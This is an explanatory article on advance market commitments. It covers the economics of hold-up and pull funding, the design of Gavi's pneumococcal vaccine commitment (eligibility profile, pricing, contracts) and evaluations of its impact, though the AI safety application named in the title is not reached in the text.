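# Advance market commitments for AI safety: what pneumococcal vaccines and carbon removal teach about buying it in advance

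## What is an advance market commitment, and what problem does it solve?

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise, made before suppliers invest, to buy or subsidise a product that meets a stated specification. Economists developed the idea for vaccines against diseases of poor countries, where many people need the vaccines but few can pay for them. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for low-income countries, ran the first AMC, for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia. Frontier, a group of companies that pays for carbon dioxide to be removed from the air, later adopted the name and much of the method. Governments or groups of companies could conceivably use the same method to buy products that make AI systems safer. Whether that makes sense depends largely on why anyone needed such an unusual contract for vaccines.

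A grant pays for effort in advance, whether or not the effort produces anything useful. Economists call this push funding. Pull funding pays only for results. Prizes and AMCs are both pull funding, but a prize usually goes in one payment to whoever finishes first, even if nobody wants the product, while an AMC pays the supplier for each unit that customers take. An ordinary purchase order also pays by the unit, but it covers goods the supplier already knows how to make, so it comes too late to influence the decision to develop them.

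### Where the idea came from

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in their book *Strong Medicine* (2004), building on Kremer's papers from 2000. They had in mind diseases such as malaria, for which no good vaccine existed. Under the bargain that Kremer, Levin and Snyder summarise in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), donors pledge to top up the price of a new vaccine that meets technical benchmarks, and in return the firm keeps its own price close to the cost of making one more dose. The top-up rewards the research, and the low price lets poor countries keep buying the vaccine.

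A working group at the Center for Global development, a Washington research institute, then turned the proposal into draft contracts. Its report, *Making Markets for Vaccines* (April 2005), uses malaria as its example. Sponsors would pay $14 of a $15 price on the first 200 million treatments, and the country receiving the vaccine would pay the other $1. That creates a market of $3 billion, roughly what a new medicine earned in rich countries. After 200 million treatments, the sponsors stop paying and the firm must keep selling at a low tail price, about $1 in the example. An independent committee would decide whether a vaccine met the specification. If a better vaccine appeared later, it could compete for whatever remained of the 200 million. The group called this "a market not a prize". It objected that the winner of a prize takes everything, so nobody has a reason to improve on the first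 product. Two months later, according to the Center's *Advance Market Commitment* page, G7 finance ministers agreed that such commitments could be a powerful incentive.

When funders rely on grants alone, they have to choose which projects to back, usually knowing less about their prospects than the researchers do. For malaria, the Center for Global Development estimated that the public and charitable money then available could take at most one candidate vaccine through large trials, leaving no fallback if it failed. Under an advance market commitment, firms choose which candidates to pursue and lose their own money when they choose badly.

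### Hold-up, with numbers

Poverty explains only part of the weak incentive. Governments and aid agencies buy most vaccines for poor countries, and once a vaccine exists they have a strong incentive to push the price down. One senior drug-company executive told the working group, "Our worst nightmare would be to discover a vaccine for AIDS," because he expected the company would have to give it away. Economists call this problem hold-up. The buyer can force the price down once the supplier has sunk its investment, and that prospect deters the supplier from investing.

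Suppose a vaccine plant costs $200 million to build, each dose then costs $2 to make, and poor countries need 100 million doses. Spread over all the doses, the plant adds $2 to the cost of each, so the firm breaks even at $4 a dose. If the buyer, an aid agency, values a dose at $7, any price between $4 and $7 leaves both sides better off.

But the firm has to build the plant before it negotiates the price. By then the $200 million has been spent, and any price above $2 is better than leaving the plant idle. The buyer knows this and offers $2.50. The firm accepts, earns $50 million over its production cost, and is $150 million worse off than if it had done nothing. A firm that expects this won't build, so the buyer gets no vaccine, even though it would have paid $5.

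An informal promise to pay a generous price won't help, because the buyer gains by breaking it. If it promises $4.50 and then pays $2.50, it saves $200 million.

Now suppose the buyer signs a contract before construction starts, agreeing to pay $3 a dose for all 100 million doses, plus a $5 top-up on each of the first 25 million. The $3 price gives the firm $1 over production cost on each dose, or $100 million in total, and the top-up adds $125 million. The resulting $225 million exceeds the plant's $200 million cost, so the firm builds it. The buyer pays an average of $4.25 a dose for something it values at $7. The firm earns most of its reward early, after which the price drops to $3 and stays there, so a health ministry can adopt the vaccine without fearing a price rise.

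Two programmes from before 2005 fit this account fairly well. The US Congress's Project BioShield legislation authorised nearly $6 billion to buy defences against biological attack but fixed no price for any product. Companies told the Center for Global Development that the law did not go far enough, and the centre pointed out that the government could still bargain hard once a product existed. The British government did better with meningitis C. It announced in 1996 that it would buy a vaccine, asked for bids on 18 million doses in 1999, and negotiated guaranteed purchases with three companies, the first of which had a licence by October 1999. But the government also helped with clinical trials and sped up regulatory review, and a vaccine was already in early development when the programme began, so it is unclear how much the promised purchase contributed.

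### A formal model

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) published the first formal analysis of advance market commitments in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. All three had advised on the design of the pneumococcal commitment, so they were partly assessing their own advice.

Their model has a donor, a firm and a poor country. The donor first sets the terms. After seeing them, the firm decides how much to invest in research and in capacity. Then the donor and the firm bargain over price and quantity. The firm maximises profit, and the donor maximises αB(q) − X, where B(q) is the health benefit to the country from q doses, X is the donor's spending, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the donor cares about the country. Bargaining gives the firm a share β of the gains from trade and the donor the rest.

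Each dose costs c to make, and the capacity behind it costs κ. If the donor owned the plant, it would add capacity until one more dose was worth only c + κ to it. A separate firm stops sooner, when one more dose is worth c + κ/β to the donor, because the firm bears the whole cost of capacity but collects only a share β of the gain from each dose. In the invented example, each dose creates a gain of $5 (worth $7, cost $2) and the firm gets 50 cents of it, so β is one tenth. If c and κ are both $2, the firm would build capacity only for doses worth at least $22 to the donor, even though each dose costs $4 including capacity.

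Suppose the donor puts a fund F in escrow (an account reserved for this one purpose) and pays a fixed subsidy per dose until the money runs out. Kremer and colleagues find that, for a close-to-market product with a single supplier, this subsidy does not increase capacity. The firm earns βF on top of the profit it would have made anyway, and βF does not depend on the size of its plant. A firm with a small plant collects the same fund more slowly, but the unspent money earns interest in the meantime. The result holds for any number of suppliers, as long as they would have run their plants at full capacity without the subsidy.

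The donor can fix this by making the firm's claim on the fund depend on how much it commits to supply. The donor sets a target quantity, and a firm that supplies a quarter of the target can claim a quarter of the money. The extra term in the firm's profit is now βF multiplied by the fraction of the target it supplies, so adding capacity always earns the firm more of the fund.

The invented example shows the same point more crudely. Suppose the firm can build a plant of any size for $2 per dose of capacity, with prices as before.

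| Doses the plant can make | Profit with no commitment | Profit with $5 on the first 25 million doses | Profit with the same $125 million shared out by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | –$37.5 million | $100 million | $6.25 million |
| 50 million | –$75 million | $75 million | $12.5 million |
| 100 million | –$150 million | $25 million | $25 million |

Under the plain top-up, the firm builds the small plant, takes the whole fund and leaves three quarters of the need unmet. In the formal model, the fund doesn't change how much capacity the firm builds. Here it favours the small plant, because the price is fixed at $3 and every dose after the 25 millionth loses money once the cost of the plant is included. If the fund is shared out by capacity instead, the firm does best by building a plant large enough for everyone.

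Sharing by capacity still leaves the plant somewhat too small in the model, because a donor that raises the payment per dose must raise it on every dose, and so keeps the payment low. An all-or-nothing contract, which pays only if the firm produces exactly the efficient quantity, solves this problem. But to write one, the donor must know that quantity, and therefore the firm's costs. The experts advising on the pneumococcal commitment interviewed people in the industry at some expense and still could not narrow the range of plausible production costs very far. A donor with so little information has to accept that a low-cost firm may be paid more than it needed, and that critics will call the difference a giveaway.

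The escrow matters because it prevents the donor from using the money for something else if bargaining fails. If the donor could do that, each dollar of subsidy would cost it a dollar in the negotiation, and the fund would have no effect on investment.

### Close and distant targets

Everything so far concerns a technologically close target, meaning a product already in late development. Much of the advice changes for a distant target, whose feasibility and form are still unknown.

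The firm must first decide whether to do the research at all, so capacity is no longer the main concern. The decision to do research depends on the total reward and hardly at all on how the donor pays it out. A plain subsidy doesn't lead the firm to build a bigger plant, but it can get the vaccine developed. The firm goes ahead if its ordinary profit plus βF covers the cost of research, though its plant will still be too small.

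The donor and the firms also know different things. Early on, researchers know better than the donor whether an approach has a chance, but nobody knows what production will cost. By the time a product is close to market, published trials show whether it works, and the firm knows its costs while the donor has to guess. Kremer and colleagues derive from this the surprising result that a commitment to buy a distant product can cost the donor less than one for a product close to market, even though it also has to pay for research. When neither side knows the production costs, the donor doesn't have to pay the firm extra for knowing them.

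The form of the contract differs too. The Center for Global Development proposed naming the suppliers in the contract if the product is close to market, and publishing an open offer that any firm could try to meet if it is still far off. With an open offer, the donor must decide how much money to reserve for later suppliers. Having several suppliers keeps prices down and protects against shortages, but reserving money for a third vaccine reduces the amount that the developer of the first can count on.

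Political incentives favour products that are close to ready. As Kremer and colleagues note, a firm with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby than a firm with only an idea, and a politician gets little credit for a vaccine that arrives after he has left office. Firms can also lobby for a specification that fits their own products and excludes their rivals'.

### Passing the test without meeting the need

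The specification problem is the risk that a product passes the written test without meeting the need behind it. It arises because a specification can list only what its writers thought of, and it is much worse for distant targets, since the writers are describing a product nobody has seen.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general difficulty in a 1991 paper on workers who have several tasks. They showed that when two tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer can measure only one, a strong financial reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other. For example, a teacher whose bonus depends on pupils' test scores must divide the same hours between preparing pupils for the test and teaching them things it leaves out. A larger bonus shifts hours towards test preparation. An employer who cares about both tasks may do better with a small bonus or a plain salary.

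An AMC works like a very strong bonus, because a vaccine that narrowly meets the specification earns the full top-up and one that narrowly misses it earns nothing from the fund. If the specification covers effectiveness but not how long a vial survives outside a refrigerator, the firm has little reason to spend money on improving the vial. When a product is nearly finished, someone can inspect the vial and add a requirement to the contract. When it is still far off, such requirements are harder to foresee, so the multitask result is a reason to rely more on grants, which resemble a plain salary.

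Kremer and colleagues keep the strong bonus but also let the country receiving the vaccine judge it. The country must pay part of the price, and the top-up is paid only when it does. This requirement is the market test. Kremer and colleagues call the country's payment a "kill switch" for products that meet the contract's terms but help nobody.

Requiring the country to pay part of the price discourages the firm from making a useless vaccine. Suppose research costs $100 million, a useful vaccine would earn the firm $60 million without any fund, and the firm's share of the fund is $50 million. A useful vaccine then yields a profit of $10 million. If the firm can skip the research and produce, at no cost, a useless vaccine that meets the written specification, it makes $50 million, so it will choose the useless one. The donor won't stop it, because the money sits in escrow until a sale releases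 it, and both sides gain by trading the useless vaccine and splitting the fund. But a country that must pay even a few cents of its own will refuse the useless vaccine. That vaccine then earns nothing, and the firm does the research for the $10 million profit. Letting the donor reject products at its discretion would work less well, because the donor could reinterpret the specification to force down the price, which would bring back the hold-up problem.

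The argument holds only if the country can recognise a useless vaccine and is spending money it would miss. The second condition can easily fail. In one variant of the model, where the country bargains directly with the firm, the firm may forgive part of the payment. The Center for Global Development would have let other donors cover the country's $1. A higher payment makes the country judge vaccines more strictly, but Kremer and colleagues warn that if the payment exceeds what a country is willing to spend, children go unvaccinated, a loss far larger than the money saved.

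The model also assumes that every vaccine is either useful or worthless, and a small payment from the buyer easily screens out the worthless ones. The payment is much less effective at screening out mediocre vaccines. Under the malaria terms, a health ministry paying $1 would sensibly accept a vaccine worth $2 to it, and the firm would collect $15.

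## How did the pneumococcal commitment define, price and pay for a dose?

The economists who proposed advance market commitments had malaria in mind, but donors first tried the idea on pneumococcus, an easier target. In February 2006, at the request of the G7 finance ministers, the World Bank convened 13 experts to compare six candidates: pneumococcus, rotavirus, human papillomavirus, malaria, HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis. They ranked pneumococcus first and malaria second. Pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) also attributes the choice to the vaccines being so far along in development that donors could hope for quick results.

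The American company Wyeth had sold a childhood pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, but it covered only seven of the bacterium's 90 known strains and left out strains 1 and 5, which cause much of the disease in Africa and Asia. By 2008 two vaccines that included those strains had reached phase III, the large trials that precede a licence. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) was testing one against ten strains, and Wyeth, which Pfizer soon bought, was testing one against thirteen. Because the vaccines were already close to ready, the donors were mainly paying for factories and for getting the vaccines to poor countries sooner.

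Five governments and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in February 2007. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* gives the shares: $635 million from Italy, $485 million from the United Kingdom, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the foundation.

### Fixing the first design

The donors' original framework, from November 2006, promised a subsidised price for early doses and left each firm to decide how many to make. Early modelling assumed a price of $6, of which the fund would pay $5. The consulting firm Applied Strategies had arrived at the fund's total of $1.5 billion by estimating how much would let firms at least break even. The ten advisers Gavi convened in 2007, including Kremer, Levin and Snyder, instead asked what a firm would do to maximise its profit. According to the Economic Expert Group's *Advance Market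 Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Expert Group Report* (2008), firms could collect the whole fund and still leave up to two thirds of the demand in poor countries unmet.

Part of the trouble was that a plain subsidy rewards a small plant as well as a large one. The framework's supply rule made this worse. Once the fund ran out, a firm had to keep supplying, at a low price, about as many doses a year as it had sold in its best subsidised year, so it could shrink that obligation by selling little while the subsidy lasted. Firms also feared building plants for customers who might never order. A new plant takes about five years to build, and its owner could earn much more by selling to rich countries.

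The group thought $1.5 billion was enough and proposed dividing it among firms by capacity. Each firm would promise to supply a set number of doses a year for at least ten years. Its share of the fund would equal its promised annual doses as a share of forecast demand, then estimated at 205 million doses a year by 2021. A higher top-up per dose would let a firm collect its share faster without making the share larger.

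All ten advisers agreed on the flaw, but not all agreed on the remedy, and nobody had yet asked the companies whether they would accept such an obligation. The group expected the companies to want something in return. It suggested paying more for the first doses or guaranteeing some purchases, for example 50% of forecast demand in the first year, falling by ten percentage points a year to 10% in the fifth. A guarantee might leave donors paying for unused doses, but the group reasoned that a wasted dose was a smaller loss than an unvaccinated child.

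Snyder and colleagues later used round numbers to simulate the effect of tying the money to capacity. With one supplier, the tie yields the full target of 200 million doses a year, against 55 million without it. Competition achieves much of the same increase, since two suppliers make 187 million without the tie. But the tie can also lead a supplier to refuse the offer. When they raised the cost of capacity from $4 to $10 a dose, the supplier refused the tied offer, though it would have made 32 million doses under the untied one. Uncertain demand had a similar effect, with no doses under the tied offer and 37 million under the untied one, which supports the group's view that donors should carry some of that risk. Snyder and Berndt had both sat on the group, so the simulation is not an independent check on its advice.

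### What counted as an eligible vaccine

A firm could collect the subsidy only for a vaccine that met the target product profile, a list of required properties. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee of 14, led by David Goldblatt of University College London, drew up the profile separately from the talks on price. The committee included immunisation officials from Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Jamaica. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2007) sets out the minimum requirements, and a supplement that Gavi published in December 2008 explains the reasons for them.

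| Property | Minimum for eligibility |
|---|---|
| Strains | Must include 1, 5 and 14; all the vaccine's strains together must account for at least 60% of samples from invasive disease in the region |
| Immune response | No worse than that from a licensed pneumococcal vaccine, by WHO's criteria |
| Safety | Comparable to the licensed vaccine or better; unsuitable only for people allergic to an ingredient |
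| Age group | Prevents disease in children under five, and works particularly in those under two |
| Doses | No more than three in the first year of life, the first at six weeks or earlier |
| Other vaccines | No clinically significant interference with vaccines given at the same time |
| Form | Liquid, 0.5 ml a dose, for injection into muscle or under the skin |
| Container | One dose, or a small number of doses |
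| Storage | Stable for at least 24 months at 2–8 °C, with a monitor on the vial that shows exposure to heat |

Invasive disease means infection of the blood, the lining of the brain or another normally sterile part of the body. The 60% threshold was a compromise between health benefit and ease of manufacture. A review of more than 60,000 samples from 169 studies in 70 countries showed that four to seven strains were enough to reach 60% in any region. Reaching 80% took another two to eight strains in most regions and 14 in Asia. Every added strain makes the vaccine harder to produce, and WHO's experts wanted several firms to be able to compete.

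They also checked the 60% threshold against a trial in The Gambia, where a nine-strain vaccine had halved invasive disease from all strains and cut child deaths by 16%. Pooled trials suggested that such vaccines prevent about 88% of invasive disease from the strains they contain. To halve invasive disease overall, a vaccine must therefore contain the strains that cause 57% of cases (0.50 ÷ 0.88). A vaccine that just met the 60% threshold should do at least as well as the one tested in The Gambia, and the estimate that vaccination was worth the money was based on that trial's results.

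A firm could test for the immune response by measuring antibodies in blood, without waiting for enough children to fall ill in another trial. Antibody levels are a proxy for protection, and the experts knew roughly how far to trust them. One Californian trial had suggested that 0.20 micrograms of antibody per millilitre predicted protection against invasive disease, and data from further trials moved the figure to 0.35. The same blood test would have made a poor specification for a vaccine against ear infections. In a Finnish study of those infections, a concentration of 0.5 predicted strong protection against strain 6B, but even the highest concentration measured predicted almost none against strain 19F.

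The rules allowed later changes to the profile only if they made it less strict, and eligibility had to rest on the 2008 strain data even if later surveys differed. Both rules protected a firm that had built its plant from buyers who might then demand more. They also prevented the specification from being updated to match changes in the strains in circulation. When a vaccine suppresses some strains, others can spread. After American children began receiving Wyeth's vaccine, invasive disease in under-fives fell by 75% across the areas under national surveillance, but by only 27% in Utah, as strains outside the vaccine became more common. The profile required monitoring after a vaccine's launch, and countries could use newer data when choosing between eligible vaccines.

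An eight-member Independent Assessment Committee decided whether a vaccine was eligible. It endorsed the profile in December 2008, six months before the launch. Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2010) lists a Tanzanian health official, a health economist and the head of a vaccine consultancy among the committee's members. A vaccine also needed WHO prequalification, a review that UN agencies require before they buy a vaccine. WHO examines the manufacturer's file, tests samples and inspects the factory. Gavi and WHO had divided the profile's criteria into two sets so that their reviews complemented each other, according to Gavi's *Minutes November 2008 meeting* (2008).

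Most of this testing existed before the commitment. The profile refers firms to WHO manuals, most of them older than the commitment, on producing these vaccines, running clinical trials, shipping vials and monitoring heat. Government regulators had their own checks, and the European Medicines Agency licensed GSK's vaccine in March 2009. Most importantly, new vaccines could be compared with Wyeth's, which was already licensed, and "no worse than the licensed vaccine" was a meaningful standard because Wyeth's vaccine demonstrably worked. In California, it had prevented 97% of invasive disease from the strains it covered, and by 2005 such disease had fallen by 94% among young American children.

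WHO's experts left the specification unfinished where no such product existed. Some researchers were working on vaccines made from proteins that many pneumococcal strains share, but only one of these vaccines had reached early trials, in adults. The commitment was open to them in principle, but several criteria would have needed rewriting, and nobody had settled how to show that they worked as well as the existing kind. The experts put off that work until the candidates were further along.

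The profile also caused trouble by allowing small multi-dose vials without preservative, a feature that everyone could have inspected. Health workers must discard these vials within six hours of opening, and clinics had little experience with them. Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned, reports delays and frustration as a result. Otherwise, the public health experts and company representatives whom Dalberg interviewed thought the profile was about right. It had little influence on the GSK and Pfizer vaccines, which were already in late trials when WHO wrote it, but other manufacturers found it a useful guide.

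### What a firm earned

Gavi launched the commitment in June 2009 with a target of 200 million doses a year. A firm that promised X million doses a year for ten years received a claim on X/200 of the $1.5 billion fund, or $7.5 million for every million doses of annual supply. The fund paid this out as a top-up of $3.50 a dose. Gavi and the country receiving the vaccine paid the rest of the price, at most another $3.50, on every dose throughout the contract. When the top-up ended, the firm received only this second amount, known as the tail price, so its income per dose halved but Gavi and the country paid the same as before. The Expert Group had recommended keeping their payment constant to spare countries a sudden rise in cost.

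The first tender, in 2010, was for 60 million doses a year. GSK, Pfizer and the Indian firms Serum Institute and Panacea Biotech had expressed interest. In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years from 2013. They also promised a combined 51 million doses for 2010 to 2012.

Thirty million is 15% of 200 million, so each company could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that would subsidise about 64 million doses, roughly 21% of the 300 million in the contract. If countries order the full amount at the highest permitted price, the payments are as follows.

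| Payer | Each of the first 64 million doses | Each of the other 236 million doses | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi and countries | $3.50 | $3.50 | $1,050 million |
| Donors' $1.5 billion fund | $3.50 | nothing | $225 million |
| Firm receives | $7.00 | $3.50 | $1,275 million |

The firm earns an average of $4.25 a dose and collects its full top-up in a little over two years. If countries order half as much, it still collects the full $225 million, but over more than four years. About 21% of any firm's doses are subsidised, because its claim on the fund grows in proportion to its total number of doses. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* shows the same formula in a December 2011 contract, in which GSK promised another 18 million doses a year and received 9% of the fund.

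After the first two contracts, 70% of the money remained for later tenders. The Expert Group had favoured buying in stages, partly to learn how much vaccine countries would order and partly because it worried that the two leading firms would otherwise use up the fund before a third could enter. But the final rules set no cap on how much one firm could win over several tenders. According to Dalberg, the designers feared that a cap would weaken competition by limiting how much business an aggressive bidder could gain.

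The tail price caused more argument. The Expert Group considered letting each firm set its own, but showed that with few competitors this could leave most countries without the vaccine. Suppose countries with 30% of the demand will pay $4.50 a dose and the rest will pay only $2. If a dose costs more than about 93 cents to supply, a firm that must charge everyone the same price makes more money by charging $4.50 and selling only to the 30%. Manufacturers strongly opposed a fixed limit on the price, since their costs years ahead were uncertain. The donors imposed one anyway, at $3.50, and both firms bid exactly that amount. Whether they would have accepted less is still in dispute.

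### Who was legally bound

The donors paid their money to the World Bank, which held it for Gavi and transferred it quarterly. The Bank also put the pledges on its own balance sheet, as an asset with a matching liability. Manufacturers could therefore rely on the Bank's credit instead of the future budgets of the Italian or Russian governments. This arrangement served the same purpose as the escrow account in the formal model. Gavi's *AMC deed amendment and restatement* (2011) dates the original agreement between Gavi and the Bank to 12 June 2009.

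A company first signed a registration agreement with Gavi and the Bank, accepting the commitment's terms and the assessment committee's role. It then signed a supply contract with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf. The contract required the company to deliver whatever countries ordered for ten years, up to the annual amount it had promised. UNICEF had the right to buy those doses but didn't have to buy most of them. It guaranteed GSK that it would buy 20% of the promised annual supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. At 30 million doses a year, the guarantee covered 13.5 million of the 300 million doses promised over ten years.

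This was much less than the Expert Group had suggested in its example. Dalberg calculated that the guarantees covered only 6% of the contracts' value, and both GSK and Pfizer said that such a small amount had hardly affected their decisions. Of the four registered manufacturers Dalberg interviewed, three regarded the donors' binding pledges as essential, but all three wanted guaranteed purchases in any future scheme. Companies would prefer guaranteed purchases anyway, but their complaint was partly justified.

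The legal guarantee covered only the smaller part of the money. Two billion doses at the tail price cost $7 billion, more than four times the donors' fund. Nobody had promised that sum in advance, and it had to come from Gavi's general budget and from the countries. Gavi's *Next Steps on the Pneumococcal AMC* acknowledged that the commitment was designed on the assumption that Gavi would fund every sound application from a country. That assumption failed in November 2009, when Gavi's board postponed a round of approvals before any doses had shipped. Without Gavi's share there would be few orders, and a firm needed orders to collect even the top-up that the World Bank was holding for it.

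Dalberg called the guarantees "relatively weak" in purely financial and legal terms. People involved in the programme told its evaluators that the public commitment still made Gavi's 2011 fundraising more likely to succeed, and that pneumococcal vaccine would have had priority if money ran short. They may well be right, but this was political pressure, which no manufacturer could have enforced in court.

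The 73 eligible countries could choose whether to order. To take part, a country had to be giving 70% of its children the standard vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, a sign that its clinics could deliver another vaccine. The poorest countries paid 20 cents a dose. Those with somewhat higher incomes started at 20 cents and paid 15% more each year, and those about to outgrow Gavi's support moved up to the full $3.50 over five years. In June 2010 Gavi's board let all 73 keep buying on the commitment's terms even after their incomes rose above the limit for new Gavi support.

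These payments were the programme's market test, but the test was weak for the poorest countries because they paid only 20 cents for a $7 dose. The Economic Expert Group warned that manufacturers could remove even this test by refunding the country's payment. Kremer and colleagues argue that a close target may not need a market test, because buyers already understand the product. WHO's specification and the reviewers who applied it were the poorest countries' main protection against a bad pneumococcal vaccine.

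## Did the pneumococcal commitment work?

Pneumococcal vaccine reached poor countries quickly and has probably saved hundreds of thousands of children. It is much harder to tell how many of them would have died without the commitment. In 2006, before the commitment existed, Gavi decided to offer the vaccine. Gavi also paid more towards the vaccine from its ordinary budget than the donors' fund did.

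### What the vaccine achieved

Nicaragua began vaccinating in December 2010. Annual supply to the 73 eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to Dalberg's final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). By the end of 2020, UNICEF had bought 1.16 billion doses, and its contracts reserved another 887 million until 2029. Precision Vaccinations (2021) reports 139 million doses for 2020 alone, 14% fewer than in 2019.

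Kremer and colleagues calculate from WHO and UNICEF data that by 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were getting all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India lowered the figure because it has by far the most children of any eligible country but didn't start giving the vaccine until 2017, and then in only five states.

Prevented deaths can't be counted directly, so researchers multiply the number of vaccinated children by an assumed rate of deaths prevented. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned, estimates that 49 million children had received all three doses by the end of 2014, and that this had averted 230,000 to 290,000 deaths by the end of 2015. The lower figure comes from a London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine model and the higher one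 from a Johns Hopkins model. The range therefore shows the difference between two models, which may be less than the true uncertainty. Neither model accounts for the protection that vaccinated children give to others or the spread of strains the vaccine doesn't cover. Boston Consulting Group thought the first omission mattered more, which would make the estimates too low.

Kremer and colleagues estimate that by early 2020 pneumococcal vaccination had reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. Like the earlier estimate, this works out at about five deaths averted per thousand children. It is well short of the original goal. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), gives that goal as 7 million child deaths prevented by 2030. Boston Consulting Group projected a little over 3 million, attributed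 the reduction to lower estimates of how many children the disease kills, and found vaccination largely on schedule.

Gavi's 2025 annual report gives much larger totals, 1.3 billion children immunised and 23 million lives saved, but these cover all the vaccines Gavi supports.

### The rotavirus comparison

To estimate what the commitment added, Kremer and colleagues compared pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi had bought at about the same time without an AMC. Rotavirus vaccine protects infants against a severe form of diarrhoea. For each vaccine, they divided the share of children in the 73 countries who had received the final dose by the share worldwide, so a value of 1 means that the poorer countries have caught up. They tracked this ratio from the year they give for each vaccine's first introduction anywhere, which is 2008 for pneumococcal and 2006 for rotavirus. Rotavirus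 vaccine took almost five years longer to catch up, or nearly twice as long.

They then asked how many children would have missed out if pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus pace. For any year after introduction, the shortfall is

(P − R) × W × N

where P is the height of the pneumococcal curve, R is the height of the rotavirus curve at the same age, W is worldwide pneumococcal coverage, and N is the number of infants in Gavi countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that worldwide coverage is 40%, the two curves stand at 0.9 and 0.5, and there are 80 million infants. Actual coverage in Gavi countries is then 36%, coverage at the rotavirus pace would be 20%, and the difference is 12.8 million children. Summing the real figures over nine years gives 67 million children. At three doses each and 0.063 years of healthy life per dose, their vaccination saved more than 12 million years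 of healthy life. Health economists call these disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs.

The result depends on the starting dates. Starting the pneumococcal curve in 2000, when Wyeth's seven-strain vaccine went on sale, would turn a lead of almost five years into a lag of about three. The later date is defensible because Wyeth's vaccine was poorly suited to Africa and Asia. But by then rich countries had been using a vaccine of this type for eight years, which probably helped its reputation.

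With rotavirus vaccine as the only comparison, we can't separate the effect of the commitment from other differences between the two vaccines. An earlier rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, had caused a rare but serious bowel problem, and until 2009 WHO restricted the ages at which infants could receive its successors. This probably reduced coverage. Gavi had also begun supporting rotavirus vaccine first, so it could apply what it had learned to pneumococcal vaccine. But most children needed only two doses of rotavirus vaccine, which should have made it easier to finish the course.

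Three reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes signed evaluations of research, generally praised the paper but questioned the comparison. Dan Tortorice asked for estimates based on other vaccines. Joel Tan tried several and judged the result fairly robust. A spreadsheet, *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment*, lists average vaccine coverage in 54 Gavi countries over 12 years: 49% for pneumococcus, 12% for rotavirus, 9% for yellow fever and 2% for human papillomavirus (HPV). Using all three comparisons instead of rotavirus alone raises the AMC's estimated effect from 37% to 38% of the avoidable disease.

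The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because neither the vaccines nor the periods are closely matched. Yellow fever doesn't occur in Asia, so Bangladesh has no reason to vaccinate against it, and HPV vaccine goes to older girls, who don't routinely visit clinics. Pneumococcal coverage runs from 2010 to 2021 and rotavirus coverage from 2006 to 2017, so Gavi had four more years of experience when the pneumococcal period began. Tan himself suspected that the estimate of healthy years saved was somewhat high, because it relies on old data and the burden of pneumococcal disease in poor countries had been falling for two decades before the commitment.

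### What the official evaluations added

Boston Consulting Group found that 53 Gavi countries introduced pneumococcal vaccine in its first six years, compared with 19 each for rotavirus vaccine and the vaccine against Hib, another bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, in their first six years. It also found that the new pneumococcal vaccines reached Gavi countries one year after rich countries. The delay had been eight years for Hib vaccine and nine for Wyeth's seven-strain pneumococcal vaccine.

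Boston Consulting Group then compared the 73 eligible countries with the 50 next poorest, which could not buy on the commitment's terms. Of those 50, only 20 had introduced the vaccine, although nearly all had higher incomes than most Gavi countries. Unlike the rotavirus comparison, this one looks at the same vaccine in both groups. But Gavi countries also received grants for introducing vaccines and strengthening clinics, along with Gavi's ordinary contribution to the price. By March 2015 Gavi had put $1.184 billion into pneumococcal vaccine, compared with $851 million from the AMC fund. The comparison therefore measures the effect of Gavi's whole programme, and Boston Consulting Group wrote only that the AMC "contributed" to the results.

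For its second evaluation, Dalberg interviewed 71 people and examined how the commitment could have changed behaviour. Gavi had assumed that health ministries would adopt the vaccine because the commitment promised steady supplies at predictable prices. But few national decision-makers knew much about the commitment. Countries adopted the vaccine because the disease killed many children, Gavi promoted it, and doses were available. According to Gavi's English summary of the evaluation, demand might well have been high without the commitment.

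The evidence for an effect on supply is better. GSK and Pfizer together invested about $500 million in extra capacity. They had planned at least part of this before the AMC launched, since they also sold to richer countries, but Boston Consulting Group concluded that each expanded further because of the commitment and its contracts. One company told Dalberg that without the AMC it would not have developed a four-dose vial, which is cheaper per dose and takes up less refrigerator space. This account comes from a company that the scheme paid, but it is specific, and the vial needed a new formulation, clinical studies and new WHO approval.

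Neither evaluation estimates the return on the donors' $1.5 billion. Boston Consulting Group thought trying to estimate it would produce nothing meaningful, and Dalberg noted that Gavi had never bought pneumococcal vaccine without the commitment, so nobody knows what price it would have paid. Kremer and colleagues also admit they lack a valid counterfactual. They argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective, at $83 per DALY at initial prices, that the AMC was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up adoption.

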